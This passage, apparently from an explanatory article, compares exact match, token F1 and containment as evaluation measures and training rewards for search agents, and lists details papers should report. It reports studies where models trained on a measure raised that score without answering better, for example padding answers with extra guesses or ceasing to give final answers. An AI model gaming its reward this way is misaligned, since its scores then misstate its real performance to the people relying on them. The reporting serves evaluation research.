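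Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it seems when they all score the same answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* ranks its training methods by exact match, F1 and containment. It doesn't count the F1 and containment rankings as independent evidence, because an unusually good or bad training run affects all three measures.

### When the measure is also the training reward

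A second measure is especially useful when a model has trained on the first, because the model may have learned to raise that score without answering better. Search agents often train on one of these measures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists exact match as the reward for Search-R1 and token F1 as the reward for ReSearch. *SAAS* (2026) uses F1 because partial credit gives a smoother training signal than a right-or-wrong score.

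Some researchers evaluate with a different measure from the one they used in training. *ZeroSearch* trains with F1 and reports exact match, while *R1-Searcher* trains with F1 and reports containment and LLM-judge scores.

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, final answers were about 18% longer with F1 as the reward than with exact match. One possible reason is that F1 can reward an extra guess. Suppose exactly one of two one-word answers is right, and each is equally likely to be. Giving one scores 0.5 on average under either reward. Giving both always scores 0.67 under F1 and 0 under exact match.

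The model trained on F1 also did worse on F1 itself. These are averages over seven benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 |

When trained with F1 alone as the reward, the model increasingly stopped giving a final answer, though the answers it did give remained about as accurate. Xu, Lu and colleagues point out that a missing answer and a wrong one both scored 0. Subtracting 0.1 for not answering and 0.1 for not searching solved the problem and gave the best scores. However, exact match also gives 0 in both cases, so the equal scores don't fully explain why the model failed only with F1.

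*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* found the opposite with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. It trained the model three times with each reward, using different random seeds, and tested it on 51,713 questions. These are the averages after at most 180 training steps:

| Training reward | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2 | 12.3 | 14.6 |
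| Exact match | 27.1 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Token F1 | 30.5 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Token F1, with 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format | 30.7 | 38.9 | 35.3 |

Training on exact match gave the lowest score on every measure, including exact match. The main problem was unfinished attempts. On questions that needed several facts, 22.8% of the model's attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on F1 alone. Among finished attempts that used two searches, however, the exact match reward produced slightly better answers than either F1 reward.

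The rewards also affected the length of the whole output, including searches and retrieved text. In the longest run, training on F1 reduced it from 6,435 tokens to 3,694, while training on exact match ended at 6,031. Xu, Lu and colleagues found longer answers, which is consistent with this because they measured only the final answer.

The evidence doesn't settle which reward is better. *R1-Searcher* favoured F1 with a 7-billion-parameter model, but a model of the same size did worse with F1 in Xu, Lu and colleagues' tests, so model size alone can't explain the disagreement. The small-model study had only three runs per reward, and in the longest run exact match eventually overtook F1 with the format reward (31.8 to 30.9).

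Rewards during training are even harder to compare. At the first measurement in that run, all three versions matched the reference exactly on 4.5% to 4.8% of questions. Their average rewards were 0.045 for exact match, 0.072 for F1 and 0.113 for F1 with the format reward, because the rewards give partial credit differently.

### What to report with the scores

The definitions of exact match and F1 vary between papers. Suppose the reference answer is "The Beatles" and the model answers "Beatles". SQuAD's cleaning removes "The", so both scores are 1. *PiCA* (2026) defines exact match as plain equality, which gives 0. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* describes lowercasing and removing punctuation but doesn't mention articles, so by that description F1 is 0.67.

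Readers need these details to interpret or reproduce a score:

- The normalisation, including what happens to articles, punctuation and numbers, and whether repeated words count.
- The software package, its version and its settings. Stelmakh and colleagues state that they used rouge-score 0.0.4 to compute rougeLsum on lowercased text with stemming.
- The number of reference answers, and whether the score is the best match or an average. In ASQA, each system's answer had two references but each human reference answer had only one, which puts the human ROUGE-L at a disadvantage.
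- The full answering prompt, with any examples or length limit. If there is an LLM judge, its name, prompt and settings matter as well.
- The average answer length for each system, and whether it covers only the final answer or the whole output. ASQA's results list word counts beside the scores, so readers can see that the passage with the higher STR-EM was three times as long as T5's answer.
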